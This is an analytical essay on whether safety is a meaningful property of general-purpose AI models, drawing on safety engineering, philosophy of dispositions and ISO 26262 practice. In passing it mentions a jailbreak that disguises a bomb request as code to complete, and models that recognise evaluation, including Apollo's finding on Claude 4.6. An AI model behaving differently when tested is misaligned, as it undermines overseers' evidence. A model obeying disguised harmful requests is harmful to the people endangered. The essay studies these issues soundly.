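# Whether safety is a well-defined property of a general-purpose AI model

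## What is being claimed when an AI model is called safe

A general-purpose AI model is a trained neural network that can do, or be adapted to do, many tasks its developer did not fix in advance, such as translating, writing software or answering medical questions. Governments, researchers and developers routinely call these models safe or unsafe, but people dispute whether the word has a definite meaning when applied to them. Some critics hold that safety is not a property a model with no fixed use, user or setting can have, so demanding proof of it is incoherent. Others reply that the demand makes sense if it is about particular catastrophes.

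The dispute has practical stakes because developers already face versions of the demand. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper, Mindermann, Galeev et al., 2026), a research agenda with more than 100 contributors, notes that developers must identify and assess risks under regulations such as the European Union's AI Act and under their own commitments. The results can determine whether a system that cost billions of dollars is released. Much of this is still voluntary. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl et al., 2026) counts twelve companies that published or updated plans in 2025 for managing the risks of more capable models, while a small number of legal regimes have begun to require such practices. Assessing risk is less demanding than demonstrating safety, but the report's previous edition (Bengio, Mindermann, Privitera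 et al., 2025) mentions frameworks that require developers to provide evidence of safety before releasing a new model.

### The model and the system around it

Someone who opens the ChatGPT app on a phone is using an AI system. The app includes a text box, standing instructions from the company, filters that block some requests and answers, and a model, the trained network that turns the typed words into a reply. The *International AI Safety Report* gives this example, with GPT-4 as the model. The same model can be part of different systems. Another firm can rent it, write new instructions for it, choose other filters and connect it to a hospital's records.

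A verdict about safety can depend on whether it applies to the model or to the whole system. Suppose a user asks how to make a bomb, the model writes out the steps, and a filter deletes them before they reach the screen. The system has blocked the instructions even though the model produced them. Similarly, a model that has only been used for chat can do new kinds of damage once somebody gives it a web browser and a credit card, even though the network itself hasn't changed. This is one reason why *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* recommends that evaluators record the version of the system, the environment in which they tested it, and the assumptions they used to infer a risk from an observed behaviour.

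The *International AI Safety Report* defines a model as general-purpose if it can perform a wide variety of tasks or if people can adapt it to do so by training it further on a smaller dataset, wording its instructions in a particular way, or building it into a larger system. A model that has been adapted to a narrower job still counts. AlphaFold 3 also counts, even though it only predicts the structures of biological molecules, because scientists can put those predictions to many distinct uses. A chess program does not count. The label does not imply human-level ability across all tasks, which is what people usually mean by artificial general intelligence. Most of the difficulty with the word "safe" arises because the definition describes a model's abilities but not its purposes.

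### How safety is defined elsewhere

Older industries have mostly defined the safety of their products in terms of risk. ISO 26262, the international standard for the safety of electrical and electronic systems in road vehicles, defines safety as the absence of unreasonable risk. Transportstyrelsen, the Swedish transport agency, quotes a similar definition from the International Civil Aviation Organization, in which safety is a state where the risks of flying "are reduced and controlled to an acceptable level". Both definitions allow for some risk, and somebody has to decide how much is unreasonable or acceptable.

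Engineers in dangerous industries also specify the use when they claim a system is safe. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given application in a given environment. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces the formal introduction of safety cases to the British nuclear industry in 1965 and their later spread to cars, healthcare and high-rise buildings. Anthropic and Google DeepMind now include safety cases in their safety frameworks, and the UK's AI Security Institute made them a research agenda in 2024. The two papers that did most to bring the idea into AI word the claim slightly differently but still tie it to a setting. Clymer and colleagues describe a rationale that a system is unlikely to cause significant harm in a particular setting, and Buhl and colleagues describe a system that is safe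 enough to deploy in a given way.

The best-known definition of AI safety, in the glossary of the *International AI Safety Report*, changed between 2025 and 2026. The 2025 glossary defines the safety of an AI system as "avoiding harmful outputs", and gives dangerous information, nefarious use and costly malfunctions as examples. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* instead defines a safe system as one that is "unlikely to cause harm, whether through malicious misuse or system malfunctions".

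The revised definition is better because it refers to harm to people rather than harmful outputs. The same paragraph on poisons can be harmless in a toxicology lecture and harmful in the hands of a poisoner. "Unlikely" also allows for degrees, which "avoiding" does not. But neither edition specifies who must be using the system or how unlikely the harm must be. This omission is a little odd, since the 2026 glossary ties a system's *reliability* to "the conditions for which it was designed" but has no such clause for its safety.

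Both entries concern the safety of an AI system, and neither glossary has an entry for the safety of a model. The 2025 definition of a safety case covered "an AI model or system", but the 2026 definition covers only "a system". The glossary gives no reason for the change, and the wording alone is too little evidence to infer a doctrine.

*Science of Safe AI* (2025), the report of a US National Science Foundation workshop organised by the computer scientist Rajeev Alur, gives no single concise definition of safety. Some participants thought of safety as keeping a machine within permitted states, such as preventing a drone from hitting the ceiling. Others thought of it as resistance to attackers, or as a relation between the machine and the people who live with it. They agreed that safety depends on context. A robot that spills water is a nuisance in a laboratory but much worse in the home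 of a person who needs assistance.

### Absolute and relative safety

Philosophers of risk, including Niklas Möller, Sven Ove Hansson and Martin Peterson (2006), distinguish an absolute sense of "safe" from a relative one. Something is safe in the absolute sense only if no harm will come of it, and in the relative sense if the risk is low enough. The two senses are in tension, and Hansson titled a 2012 paper *Safety is an inherently inconsistent concept*.

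Authorities disagree about whether safety is absolute or relative. The safety engineer Nancy Leveson, quoted by the computer scientist Peter Ladkin, gave an absolute definition in 1995: "freedom from accidents or losses". The car and aviation definitions are relative. DNV's *Safety is our Top Priority?*, an essay from a company that certifies ships and industrial plant, describes the absolute conception as a state that one either has or does not have. Ordinary speakers seem to lean towards the relative conception. A 2015 study of everyday English by Max Boholm, Möller and Hansson found that people often use "safe" in the comparative, as in "safer". According to the study's abstract, reproduced on the food-safety site barfblog, this is evidence against any all-or-nothing reading.

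In the absolute sense, "this model is safe" is quite well defined, at least once somebody has listed the losses that count, but it is almost certainly false. The *International AI Safety Report* found in 2025 that no method could reliably prevent even overtly unsafe outputs. A general-purpose model that could never contribute to any loss would also be very unusual, since even a kitchen knife can contribute to one. The objection that the claim lacks a meaning is therefore plausible only for the relative sense, which the car and aviation industries use and which is incomplete until further details are specified.

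Hansson (2006) argues in *Safe Design* that relative safety requires more than low risk, where risk combines the probability of a harm with its severity. Safety in his account also has to deal with uncertainty, including uncertainty about failures that nobody has thought of. The Swedish agency's training material, by contrast, calls safety the antonym of risk. Hansson gives the example of a builder who produces a convincing plan for an unsinkable ship. The calculated probability of sinking is so low that lifeboats would cost more than $1 billion for each life they could be expected to save, so they fail a cost-benefit analysis. Hansson thinks that a good engineer should fit them anyway, because the calculation may be wrong. His argument has some force for AI models, whose inner workings even their developers understand poorly.

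### Undefined, false and unproven

Someone who objects to the claim "this model is safe" may mean that it is false, that nobody can show it to be true with present methods, or that it leaves too much unspecified to be true or false. People often treat these objections as one, but they call for different replies.

The simplest way for a safety claim to fail is to be false. A company claims that its chatbot will not explain how to build a bomb, but a user gets the explanation by disguising the request as computer code for the chatbot to complete. The claim is clear, so one counterexample is enough to refute it.

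A safety claim can also be clear but lack evidence, which is a serious problem for anyone who has to demonstrate safety. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* recounts that in 2025 several developers released new models with extra safeguards because they could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological or chemical weapons. Everyone involved understood what would count as such help. The same report describes an "evaluation gap": results on tests before release do not reliably predict what a model will do in the world, partly because some models can tell when they are being tested. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* cites Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, which found that Anthropic's Claude 4.6 often expressed awareness that it was being evaluated. Apollo concluded that its tests could not provide reliable evidence of whether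 the model was aligned, that is, whether it would behave as people intended.

If a safety claim is undefined, more testing cannot settle it. Two people could agree on every fact about a model, including what it answers, to whom, how often, and what happened afterwards, and still disagree about whether it is safe. One might call it safe because it has never helped anyone make a weapon, while the other calls it unsafe because it flatters people in distress. They disagree because they mean different things by "safe".

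Whether safety is a well-defined property of a general-purpose model concerns only this last complaint, that "safe" has no meaning when applied to a model. Scandals over harmful chatbots and the poor state of testing do not bear on that question. If anything, they count against the complaint, because the claim that a model is safe has to mean something before it can be false. A critic who holds that the word has no meaning for a model cannot also hold, in the same sense of the word, that the leading models are unsafe.

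### The parts of a safety claim

A complete claim of relative safety identifies the thing assessed, the conditions of use, the harm, and the level of risk that somebody is prepared to tolerate, and it gives evidence. For a bridge, the thing assessed is the finished structure, the conditions are road traffic up to a certain weight, and the harm is collapse. Engineers often express the tolerated risk indirectly through a safety factor. With a factor of two, the bridge should bear twice the greatest load it will meet in practice. The evidence consists of the calculations, the tests of the steel, and the record of similar bridges.

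A safety claim about an AI model can refer to the bare network or to the network with its filters, tools and instructions, and speakers often don't say which they mean. A company may test the filtered product and then describe the result as a finding about the model.

To identify the harm, Hansson asks "safe against what?". People dive from bridges, throw things from them at boats and sometimes kill themselves by jumping, but the profession has traditionally held designers responsible for little beyond the strength of the structure. A bridge can therefore count as safe even if people die at it every year. The term "safe bridge" is still meaningful because custom settles which harms it covers. AI has no such custom yet. Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *What Is AI Safety?*, found no consensus on what belongs to the field. Many researchers reserve the term for catastrophic risks from future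 systems, while Harding and Kirk-Giannini want it to cover every harm from AI, including biased decisions and breaches of privacy. This disagreement is about the scope of the field, but it also makes claims that a particular model is safe ambiguous.

Someone has to choose how much risk to tolerate, because evidence alone cannot determine it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines risk tolerance as the level of risk that an individual or organisation is willing to take on. Two regulators with identical data may therefore reasonably reach opposite verdicts on whether a model is safe. This makes safety relative to a standard, but not vague, as long as someone states the standard in words or as a number.

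Evidence differs from the other parts of a safety claim because it determines whether to believe the claim, not what the claim means. Hansson's lifeboat example still gives a reason to state the evidence along with the claim, since a low estimate of risk is of little use to a passenger if the estimate is unreliable. People also disagree about what should count as evidence. Feakins and colleagues argue that an aircraft is not safe to fly merely because it did not crash when tested. They object that safety cases for AI rely on tests of the finished product, whereas an aircraft engineer would point first to the decisions made throughout design.

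The last part of the claim is the conditions of use, which are nearly trivial to specify for a bridge but not for a general-purpose model. The same model may give medical advice, look for weaknesses in computer code and produce photographs, for people its developer will never meet. Hansson observes that no designer can predict all the future uses and misuses of a product, so bridges have this problem too, to a lesser degree. The critics hold that the problem is so much greater for a general-purpose model that its conditions of use cannot be properly specified.

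## The argument that "safe" has no meaning without a use

Hardly anyone disputes that one person can do harm with a model that is harmless in another person's hands. From this, the critics conclude that "safe" has no meaning without a use. Their argument runs roughly as follows.

1. Whether something is safe depends on its context of use, that is, on who uses it, for what, with which tools and in what surroundings.
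2. A claim that something is safe therefore has a definite meaning only if somebody has specified the context of use.
3. A general-purpose model, considered apart from any product, has no specified context of use.
4. So the claim that a general-purpose model is safe has no definite meaning, and it makes no sense to demand proof of it.

Critics have come to this conclusion, or close to it, from several directions. Not all of them go as far as the last step.

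### Missing information

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the best-known version of this argument in their March 2024 essay *AI safety is not a model property*. They hold that a question about AI safety has no meaning until someone specifies the context, and they give three examples of misuse.

Narayanan and Kapoor's main example is phishing, in which an attacker sends an email to get the recipient to open a harmful link or attachment. In their own small tests, they found that language models can write persuasive phishing emails tailored to one person from public information. But the text of such an email is often unremarkable. It may mention an urgent deadline and ask the recipient to click on a link. The harm comes from the linked page, which the attacker doesn't need to show the model. To be certain that a model would never write a phishing email, a developer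 would have to stop it from writing emails at all, which would also end its use in marketing.

Narayanan and Kapoor make much the same argument about biological weapons. Information about making pathogens is already on the internet, they argue, and a would-be terrorist has more trouble obtaining raw materials, keeping cell cultures alive without getting infected, and spreading the result. A model might help with those steps, but most of the questions would concern synthetic biology in general, so the model would have to refuse to assist with any bioengineering to guarantee that it gave no help. Disinformation can also be made from true statements. Narayanan and Kapoor cite research in which true but misleading content on social media increased vaccine hesitancy 50 times as much as false content did. A propagandist could ask a model for accurate summaries of news stories and add the misleading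 framing afterwards.

The examples work because a model that receives exactly the same words from a harmless user and an attacker, and nothing else, will produce the same range of answers for both. Any training that makes it refuse the attacker will also make it refuse the harmless user. Better training does not solve this, because nothing the model receives distinguishes the two people.

This is a good argument about refusals but a weaker one about the meaning of "safe". The phishing example works only because everyone can understand the claim that a model helps phishers and see that it is true. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves write that red teaming, the practice of attacking a model to find its weaknesses, should not be expected to settle whether a model can be misused, because "the answer is always yes". That question must be meaningful if it has a known answer. The biological example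 also depends partly on the empirical question of how much a model adds to what a terrorist could find elsewhere. The developers who added safeguards to their new models in 2025 were evidently less sure of the answer than Narayanan and Kapoor.

In a later essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor argue slightly more cautiously that whether a capability is harmful depends on context "that the model often lacks". They accept that a model with extensive access to a user's personal information could better judge the user's intentions, but they advise against giving it that access. Doing so would expose private data to theft and break the basic security rule that each part of a system should have only the access it needs. The model therefore lacks this information for practical reasons, and supplying it would improve the model's refusals without changing what "safe"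 means.

Narayanan and Kapoor also concede some exceptions, including sexual images of children and copyrighted text that a model has memorised and repeats. Sexual images of children are harmful whatever anyone does with them, so a model should refuse to make them. They originally listed intimate images made without the subject's consent as well, but withdrew the example when a reader pointed out that a model cannot verify consent. They still think blocking all nudes is a worthwhile trade-off, since much less is lost than by blocking all emails. The dispute over intimate images is therefore about how much is lost by refusing harmless requests, and weighing that loss requires a fairly clear idea of the harm.

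They describe the essay as "primarily about misuse", but think the argument also applies, less strongly, to many other failures, such as bias and accidents. They make an exception for the harm that results when people rely too much on a flawed model for legal or medical advice, and say that it does make sense to study models in that case. One reader of AI Snake Oil, the newsletter that carried the essay, raised a different risk, that a model might do something malicious when no user has asked it to. No attacker is hiding a purpose there, and the user would like to know beforehand whether the model will act against them. The reader thought that this "seems a model property".

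The essay's recommendations rely on judgements about the risk of models. Narayanan and Kapoor want people to assess marginal risk, the risk that releasing a model adds to the risk from existing models and other technologies. With a larger group of colleagues, they concluded that the marginal risk of open models was low for the automated discovery of software vulnerabilities but substantial for intimate images made without consent. Both conclusions are about releasing a type of model, for a named harm and against a stated baseline, and nobody could reach them if safety questions about models had no meaning.

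### Motors, guns and systems

The machine-learning researcher Andrew Ng took up the essay's claim in *Blenders Versus Bombs* (2024), a letter against SB-1047, a California bill on large models that never became law. Ng compares a model to an electric motor, which can go into a blender, an electric car, a dialysis machine or a guided bomb. Ng argues that nobody can tell whether a blender is safe by examining its motor, and that safety is therefore a property of applications, not of technologies or models.

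The comparison supports a weaker claim than this. A good motor does not make a blender safe, since the lid may still come off. But a motor that catches fire makes all of these machines dangerous, and anyone who buys motors would want to know that in advance. In any case, Ng's complaint about the bill is that it asked for too much. For instance, it could have made developers liable if somebody used their models to cause $500 million of damage, and Ng thinks no developer can guarantee that this won't happen. He may be right, but the outcome that developers would have to prevent is quite definite.

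Roel Dobbe of Delft University of Technology gives a more careful version, drawn from safety engineering. In *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (2025), a response to the first *International AI Safety Report*, Dobbe follows Nancy Leveson in treating safety as a property of a whole system. That system includes the software, its users and operators, their work instructions and the organisation around them. Its safety depends on how all of these behave together, so nobody can establish it by examining only one of them.

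An accident at a chemical plant in England illustrates the idea. The plant's computer was programmed to respond to any fault by leaving all the controls as they were and sounding an alarm. One day it received a signal that the oil in a gearbox was low, just after a catalyst had gone into the reactor, when the computer had only begun to increase the flow of cooling water. It sounded the alarm and kept the flow at its low rate, so the reactor overheated and discharged its contents into the atmosphere. No part had failed, and the computer had done what its specification required, so it would have passed a test against that specification.

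Dobbe argues that people who work on AI safety mistake reliability for safety. A single part of a system can be reliable, so it makes sense to measure a model's reliability. But a reliable model is not enough for safety, because an accurate facial recognition system can help a malicious user marginalise a group of people more effectively. Safety also does not always require a reliable model. A wrong weather forecast from an AI model seldom endangers an aircraft, because real-time measurements correct the forecast and pilots train for sudden changes.

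Leveson (2026) makes the same distinction in *Safety-III*: "Safety depends on context, while reliability does not." In Leveson's example, firing a gun in an empty desert, pointed away from oneself, is both reliable and safe. Firing it in a crowded shopping mall is not safe, although the gun is just as reliable.

This contrast between safety and reliability is too sharp, because reliability also depends on context. Engineers usually define it as the probability that a part will meet its specification for a stated time under stated conditions, and a gun that never jams in the desert may well jam in mud. Reliability seems independent of context only because the specification already includes the conditions. If dependence on conditions made "safe" meaningless for a part, it would also make "reliable" meaningless, but Dobbe and Leveson both need "reliable" to have a meaning for parts.

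Dobbe concludes that without a description of the context "we cannot make any claims on safety", and calls safe general-purpose AI an oxymoron. But when Dobbe asks whether general-purpose AI systems are fundamentally unsafe, the answer is "In some ways, yes." If so, the claim that such a system is safe is false rather than undefined. Dobbe's reasons also fit that reading better. General systems enter more complex domains, nobody understands their inner workings well, and the people who build them are far from the people who know the hospital or factory where the systems will run. Dobbe sensibly suggests using simpler models or other solutions in many safety-critical settings, which assumes that one can compare the safety of the options.

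### Missing ratings and endless lists

David Manheim's version of the argument is about specification. Engineers verify a product by checking it against requirements written beforehand. A metal rod, for example, might be rated to hold a certain load for a certain time within a certain temperature range. A tester can heat the rod and load it to see whether it holds, and the same rod may pass at one temperature and fail at another. Manheim argues that language models have no comparable specification. Testers look for the failures they already know about, but no document states what the model must do, what it must not do and where nobody should use it, so there are no requirements for the model to meet or fail.

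Manheim concludes from this that testing a model's safety without a standard is meaningless, but also that a model released without a standard, and without clear instructions about where people can use it, is unsafe. The easiest way to reconcile these conclusions is to read "unsafe" as "not shown to be safe", much as an inspector might close a theatre that has no fire certificate.

The rod example also suggests an objection. If a rod in a car meets a safety standard and somebody then abolishes the standard, the rod still bears the same load and the car is just as safe as before. People lose a reason to trust the rod and an agreement about which loads and temperatures matter. They could probably reconstruct that agreement quickly for metal rods, but they have never had one for language models.

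Perhaps nobody could write such a standard, because a general-purpose model can do too many things. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser who helped write the US government's AI Action Plan, raised this worry in Shapira's *Max Tegmark vs. Dean Ball*, a podcast debate from November 2025. Max Tegmark, an MIT professor, had proposed that AI companies should have to satisfy a regulator before they release a powerful system, as drug companies do. Ball replied that regulators don't generally ask anyone to prove a negative. The US aviation authority requires affirmative statements, mostly about subsystems, such as that an engine's turbines have a certain chemistry that meets a technical standard, rather than proof that a plane won't crash. Ball then asked what the affirmative statements could be for systems that are "by their very nature extremely general".

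If a claim that a model is safe covers every use, there is no good answer to the question of what must go right. The list for an airliner is very long but finite because an airliner has one job, while the list for a model that writes contracts, diagnoses rashes and looks for bugs in software would never end. Ball allowed that somebody might formulate a narrower statement about existential risk for companies to prove, but he feared that politics would add requirements until a regulator could block a useful model because it might put people out of work. Tegmark answered that the law should name the outcomes that society will not accept.

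Ball imagined a law under which the Supreme Court would vote on whether each new model was likely to take over the world. He would not support such a law, but he would not worry about its results, because he expected all nine justices to vote no. Ball evidently thinks that this narrow question about a model has an answer, and that he knows it.

### Toxicity and fragility

In all four versions, the premise is that safety depends on context, and the conclusion is that safety is undefined until somebody names the context. This inference fails in general, because many well-defined properties depend on conditions. Philosophers call a large group of these properties dispositions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Dispositions* (2006) explains that people usually describe a disposition by its stimulus conditions (what sets it off) and its manifestation (what then happens). A glass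 is fragile because it would break if struck, and sugar is soluble because it would dissolve in water, even if nobody ever puts it there. Similarly, a model could be unsafe before anyone has used it, because of what would happen if they did.

Everyday words such as "fragile" and "poisonous" do not state the conditions they depend on. The philosopher David Lewis therefore recommended analysing such words in two steps. The first is to spell out the conditions and the result, so that "poisonous" might become "disposed to cause death when swallowed". The second is to ask what it is for something to have that disposition.

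Toxicity is an especially close analogy for safety. Almost every substance is toxic in some circumstances and harmless in others. Enough water will kill a person, cyanide in a sealed bottle hurts nobody, and a chocolate bar that a child can eat safely can kill a small dog. Toxicologists therefore state the species, the dose and the route into the body, and they still treat toxicity as a well-defined property of the substance.

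The encyclopedia also discusses a fragile glass that does not break when struck because it is inside protective packing. Some philosophers say the glass is still disposed to break when struck, but the packing masks this disposition. Others say it is only disposed to break when struck *without the packing*. Both groups agree about everything that would happen to the glass. A dangerous model behind a filter is similar. One person may call it unsafe but contained, while another calls it safe as long as the filter works, and they may disagree only about wording.

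"Safety is not a model property" can also mean that safety isn't intrinsic to a model, so that two identical networks could differ in safety because of their surroundings. Lewis thought all dispositions were intrinsic. Vulnerability looks like a counterexample, because a town becomes less vulnerable when its inhabitants build a wall around it, even if nothing inside the town changes. If safety is like vulnerability, Dobbe and Leveson are right that nobody can discover it by examining the model alone, but it would still be as well defined as vulnerability is.

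Anyone who defines safety for a model also has to decide whether harm through misuse counts against the model or only against the attacker. Lewis's example of a styrofoam dish raises a similar problem for fragility. The dish is not fragile, but it makes a distinctive sound when struck, and somebody nearby hates that sound so much that they tear the dish apart whenever they hear it. So the dish would break if struck, but only because another person interferes. Lewis's solution was to require that a fragile thing break through a direct and standard process. A phishing email does its harm through the attacker's web page, which is not very direct. Examining the network more closely will not settle whether that harm counts against the model, because this is a choice about the definition of safety.

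The comparison with fragility has a limit that favours the critics. People can call a glass fragile without naming any conditions because they share a rough idea of the knocks a glass gets in a kitchen, though the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that it is hard to say whether twisting and shaking count as well as striking. A general-purpose model has no such typical setting, so someone who calls it safe without naming conditions cannot count on listeners to assume the same ones.

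### Completing the claim

The philosopher of language Kent Bach studied sentences with this kind of gap in *Conversational Impliciture* (1994). "Steel isn't strong enough" is grammatical and all its words have meanings, but it is not true or false until one knows what the steel is supposed to be strong enough for. According to Bach, it does not even express the weak claim that steel isn't strong enough for something or other. The listener has to supply the missing purpose, such as supporting a 500-storey building.

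"Model m is safe" is incomplete in the same way, because it leaves out the context of use, which someone has to supply. If it meant "safe in at least one use", it would be true of every model, since any model is safe on a disconnected computer, and if it meant "safe in every possible use", it would be false of every capable model. People can often infer the context from the conversation. Two engineers who have spent the morning on a hospital's appointment software can say "the model is safe" and understand each other. When a company says the same thing in a press release, readers have much less information about which use it means.

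Suppose people have agreed on the harm and on t, the highest risk of it they will tolerate. Let R(m, c) be the risk of that harm when people use model m in context c. This risk depends on the context, but there are three ways to use it to define safety for the model alone.

The simplest is to fix one context, c₀, and claim that R(m, c₀) < t. Dobbe's method leads to claims of this kind. Engineers set safety goals for the whole system and then translate them into requirements on its parts, including the model. The model either meets its requirements or fails them. The claim is clear, but it covers only one use. A company can test a ready-made model against its own requirement, so a reader of AI Snake Oil exaggerated in complaining that if every application had its own safety requirement, each would need a new model at a cost of around a hundred million dollars. But the company would have to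 repeat the test for every new use, and most of the attraction of a general-purpose model is that nobody has to start from scratch.

A developer can instead declare a class of contexts, C, and claim that R(m, c) < t for every c in C. The class might be "adults who use the model through our app, with the filters on, for anything except medical advice". A description is enough, without a list, as long as people can tell which uses fall inside it. Societies already judge many products this way. A law teacher who commented on Narayanan and Kapoor's essay pointed out that terrorists have used planes as weapons and that pharmaceuticals contributed to the opioid crisis. Regulators still ask whether planes and drugs are safe in ordinary use, and perhaps in slightly negligent use, separately from malicious use.

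The claim has to hold for every context in the class, so a single failure makes it false. A developer can make the claim easier to satisfy by leaving out difficult uses, which is a reason to read the description of the class before the result. Some developers instead claim that their model cannot cause a particular harm in any realistic use, which makes the class about as wide as it can usefully be.

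The remaining option is to average over expected uses. If p(c) is the share of uses in context c, then "m is safe" means that the sum of p(c) × R(m, c) over all contexts is less than t. Some philosophers treat fragility similarly, calling one object more fragile than another if it would break in more of the relevant circumstances. An average has the advantage of counting dangerous uses without letting a single very rare one determine the result.

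The same model can be safe under one of these claims and unsafe under another. In an invented example, the tolerated risk is one serious harm in 100,000 uses. Office work makes up 90% of the model's uses, with a risk of one in 10 million. Programming makes up 9.9%, with a risk of one in a million. The remaining 0.1% are attacks, which cause serious harm one time in a thousand. The model is safe for office work, and for the class of office work and programming together, but not for a class that includes attacks. Averaged over all uses, the risk is about 1.2 in a million, well below the tolerated level, so the model is safe by that standard.

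The average is also the least stable of the three. If attackers hear that the model is useful and their share of the uses rises from 0.1% to 1%, while programming's share falls by the same amount, the average risk rises to just over one in 100,000 and the model becomes unsafe, even though nobody has changed the network. A developer that rents out access to a model can at least watch for such a change, but one that has released the weights for anyone to download may have no idea what the shares are.

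### Which versions survive

The argument shows that the sentence "this model is safe" is incomplete, and that a legislator who demands proof of it without saying more has not yet demanded anything definite. It does not show that safety is meaningless for a general-purpose model, because anyone can complete the sentence by specifying a context of use.

Manheim's version of the argument holds up best, because Manheim objects that nobody has written the specification, and a reasonable response is to write one. Ball's question is still a serious objection to any demand that covers all harms in all uses, but a much weaker objection to a demand about one named harm, as Ball more or less admitted.

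Narayanan and Kapoor are still right that there is a limit to what developers can achieve by training models to refuse. If the declared class includes attackers whose requests look ordinary, and the harm is one like phishing, a capable model will probably fail however well its developer has trained it. A developer who wants to make a true claim will have to narrow the class or add defences outside the model, such as the email scanners that Narayanan and Kapoor recommend. Their argument does not apply to a model that acts against its users unprompted, and it applies only weakly where the request reveals the purpose.

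Dobbe's warning is sound, because a test of the bare network cannot show that a hospital is safe. The hospital's safety also depends on its staff, procedures and other machines. But the model can meet or fail the requirements that the hospital has set for it, so safe general-purpose AI is the oxymoron Dobbe describes only if "safe" is meant in its absolute sense.

Some of the published disagreement is more about where to put safeguards than about what "safe" means. The title of Cullen O'Keefe's reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property* (2024), means that it sometimes makes sense to intervene on the model, and at other times on the system or the setting in which people use it. This is true, and Narayanan and Kapoor largely agree, since they do not think that aligning models is useless. But a developer can build safeguards into a model without believing that safety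 is a property of models. Ball's remark that the authorities inspect the restaurant that serves a sandwich, and not the computer that helped to order the ham, is also about where rules work best.

The critics' view is hard to apply in practice because the developer of a general-purpose model has to declare a class of uses before it knows who the users will be. A narrow class will exclude most users, and the developer may be unable to support a claim of safety for a wide one. Makers of valves and microchips have a milder form of this problem, which they handle by writing down the conditions they assume and leaving the buyer to check that they hold.

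## How engineers assess a part before its use is known

Car makers buy many parts from suppliers who don't know which vehicle a part will end up in. ISO 26262, the road-vehicle standard, has a procedure for such parts and calls them safety elements out of context. ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 10* (2018) gives examples for a system, a piece of hardware and a piece of software. Despite the name, the supplier assumes a context, and the buyer later checks whether the assumption was right.

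### Assuming a context

Safety work under ISO 26262 normally begins with the vehicle. The car maker describes a function such as steering, works out which hazards it could cause, sets goals for preventing them, and turns those goals into requirements on individual parts. A supplier that doesn't know which vehicle its part will go into can't begin this way. In *Using Safety Contracts to Guide the Integration of Reusable Safety Elements*, Šljivo, Gallina and colleagues describe what the supplier does instead.

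1. The supplier assumes a use for the part, including the equipment around it and the hazards it could contribute to.
2. It derives safety requirements from this assumed use, much as a car maker would from a real design.
3. It builds the part and collects evidence, such as test results and inspection reports, that the part meets the requirements.
4. It hands over the part together with the assumptions. The integrator, the firm that builds the part into a vehicle, compares the assumed requirements with the real ones and checks that the assumptions hold. If one of them fails, the integrator has to work out what difference that makes.

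The conditions that the supplier passes on are called assumptions of use. *Abbreviations and Definitions*, part of the chip maker Microchip's safety documentation, defines them as assumptions about the conditions in which customers use the company's components, and requires somebody to verify each one. Suppliers usually put them in a safety manual. *Best Practice Guideline*, from the German industry association ZVEI, says the manual describes the constraints on integrating the part and the work that integration requires.

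Šljivo and colleagues work through the example of software that moves the lifting arm of a wheel loader, a construction vehicle that shovels and carries material, to a preset position. They assume that the software could contribute to two hazards, an unintended movement of the arm and a leak of hydraulic fluid, and they derive six requirements. One is that the arm must stop within 0.04 radians (a little over two degrees) of the preset position. The software can guarantee this only if the angle sensor is accurate to 0.02 radians, the machinery that moves the arm is accurate to 0.01, and the stored position adds no error, which leaves 0.01 radians of error for the software itself.

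They then put the software into two machines. The smaller one often works outside construction sites, at jobs that need precision. It has a better sensor and a check on the stored position, so it meets the assumptions and the guarantee holds. The larger machine works on closed sites, and its arm is not accurate enough to meet the assumptions. The guarantee does not apply to it, but isn't needed there, because an arm that stops slightly out of place on a closed site is a quality problem, not a safety problem. Other assumptions must hold in every machine. For instance, the software must switch itself off above a set speed, which can be at most 20 km/h. The integrators chose 20 km/h for the larger machine and 10 km/h for the smaller.

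The critics are right that a part's contribution to safety depends on where it is used. But before anyone has chosen a machine for it, the supplier can still claim something definite, though narrower than "the part is safe", which is that the part will behave in a certain way if certain conditions hold. *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems* (Adler and Klaes, 2022) divides safety claims similarly. The supplier claims that a component has certain safety properties, the manufacturer claims that the whole machine is acceptably safe for its intended use, and the company operating the machine claims that it is acceptably safe as actually used on the company's premises.

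Adler and Klaes also give the example of a machine component that detects whether a worker is in a certain area. If it relies on an infrared camera, its design assumes that the worker's body heat is detectable through their clothes. No other component can make that true, so the assumption may become a rule about what workers are allowed to wear.

### A motor for any car

Ng used the electric motor to argue that safety belongs to applications. In *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety*, McDermid, Jia and Habli (2025) describe a real attempt, on which one of them advised, to assess an electric motor out of context. It was a flat "pancake" motor for electric vehicles. A car might have one on each wheel, or one on the rear axle and one on each front wheel. It might also drive only the rear wheels, with one motor on the axle or one for each wheel.

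The effects of a motor fault differ between these layouts. A motor that pushes too hard speeds the car up if it drives the whole rear axle, but if it drives only one wheel, it also pulls the car to one side. If a motor stops, a car with four motors keeps most of its drive, while a car with one loses all of it. The supplier can design for the worst layout, which makes the motor more expensive for customers who don't need the extra protection, or it can assume one layout and give up the customers who prefer another.

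McDermid and colleagues warn that the supplier needs to analyse every possible use, which is more complex than analysing a single actual design. But a supplier that sells the same motor to a dozen car makers may still save work overall, since each car maker has to check only the assumptions. *Safety Element out of Context* (2012), published a year after the first edition of the standard, discussed how hard it was to apply this division of labour in a supply chain that runs from chip makers through parts suppliers to car makers.

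Four layouts were enough to make the motor a hard case, and the motor did only one thing in all of them.

### Upstream and downstream safety

McDermid and colleagues use the term "downstream safety" for the assessment of a system in its context of use. An engineer starts from a hazard, such as a syringe pump delivering the wrong dose, traces it back to the faults that could cause it, and adds controls until the risk is acceptable. The context determines which controls matter. A humanoid robot in a care home needs a limit on the force it can apply to frail people. If the same robot works in a factory, the people most at risk are probably the maintenance staff, and the most important control may be a way to switch off its autonomy before they start work.

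Developers of general-purpose models mostly practise upstream safety. They test what a model can do, hire people to attack it, and adjust the model or add safeguards in response. They generally assess risks, such as help with biological weapons or with attacks on computer systems, without a particular product in mind.

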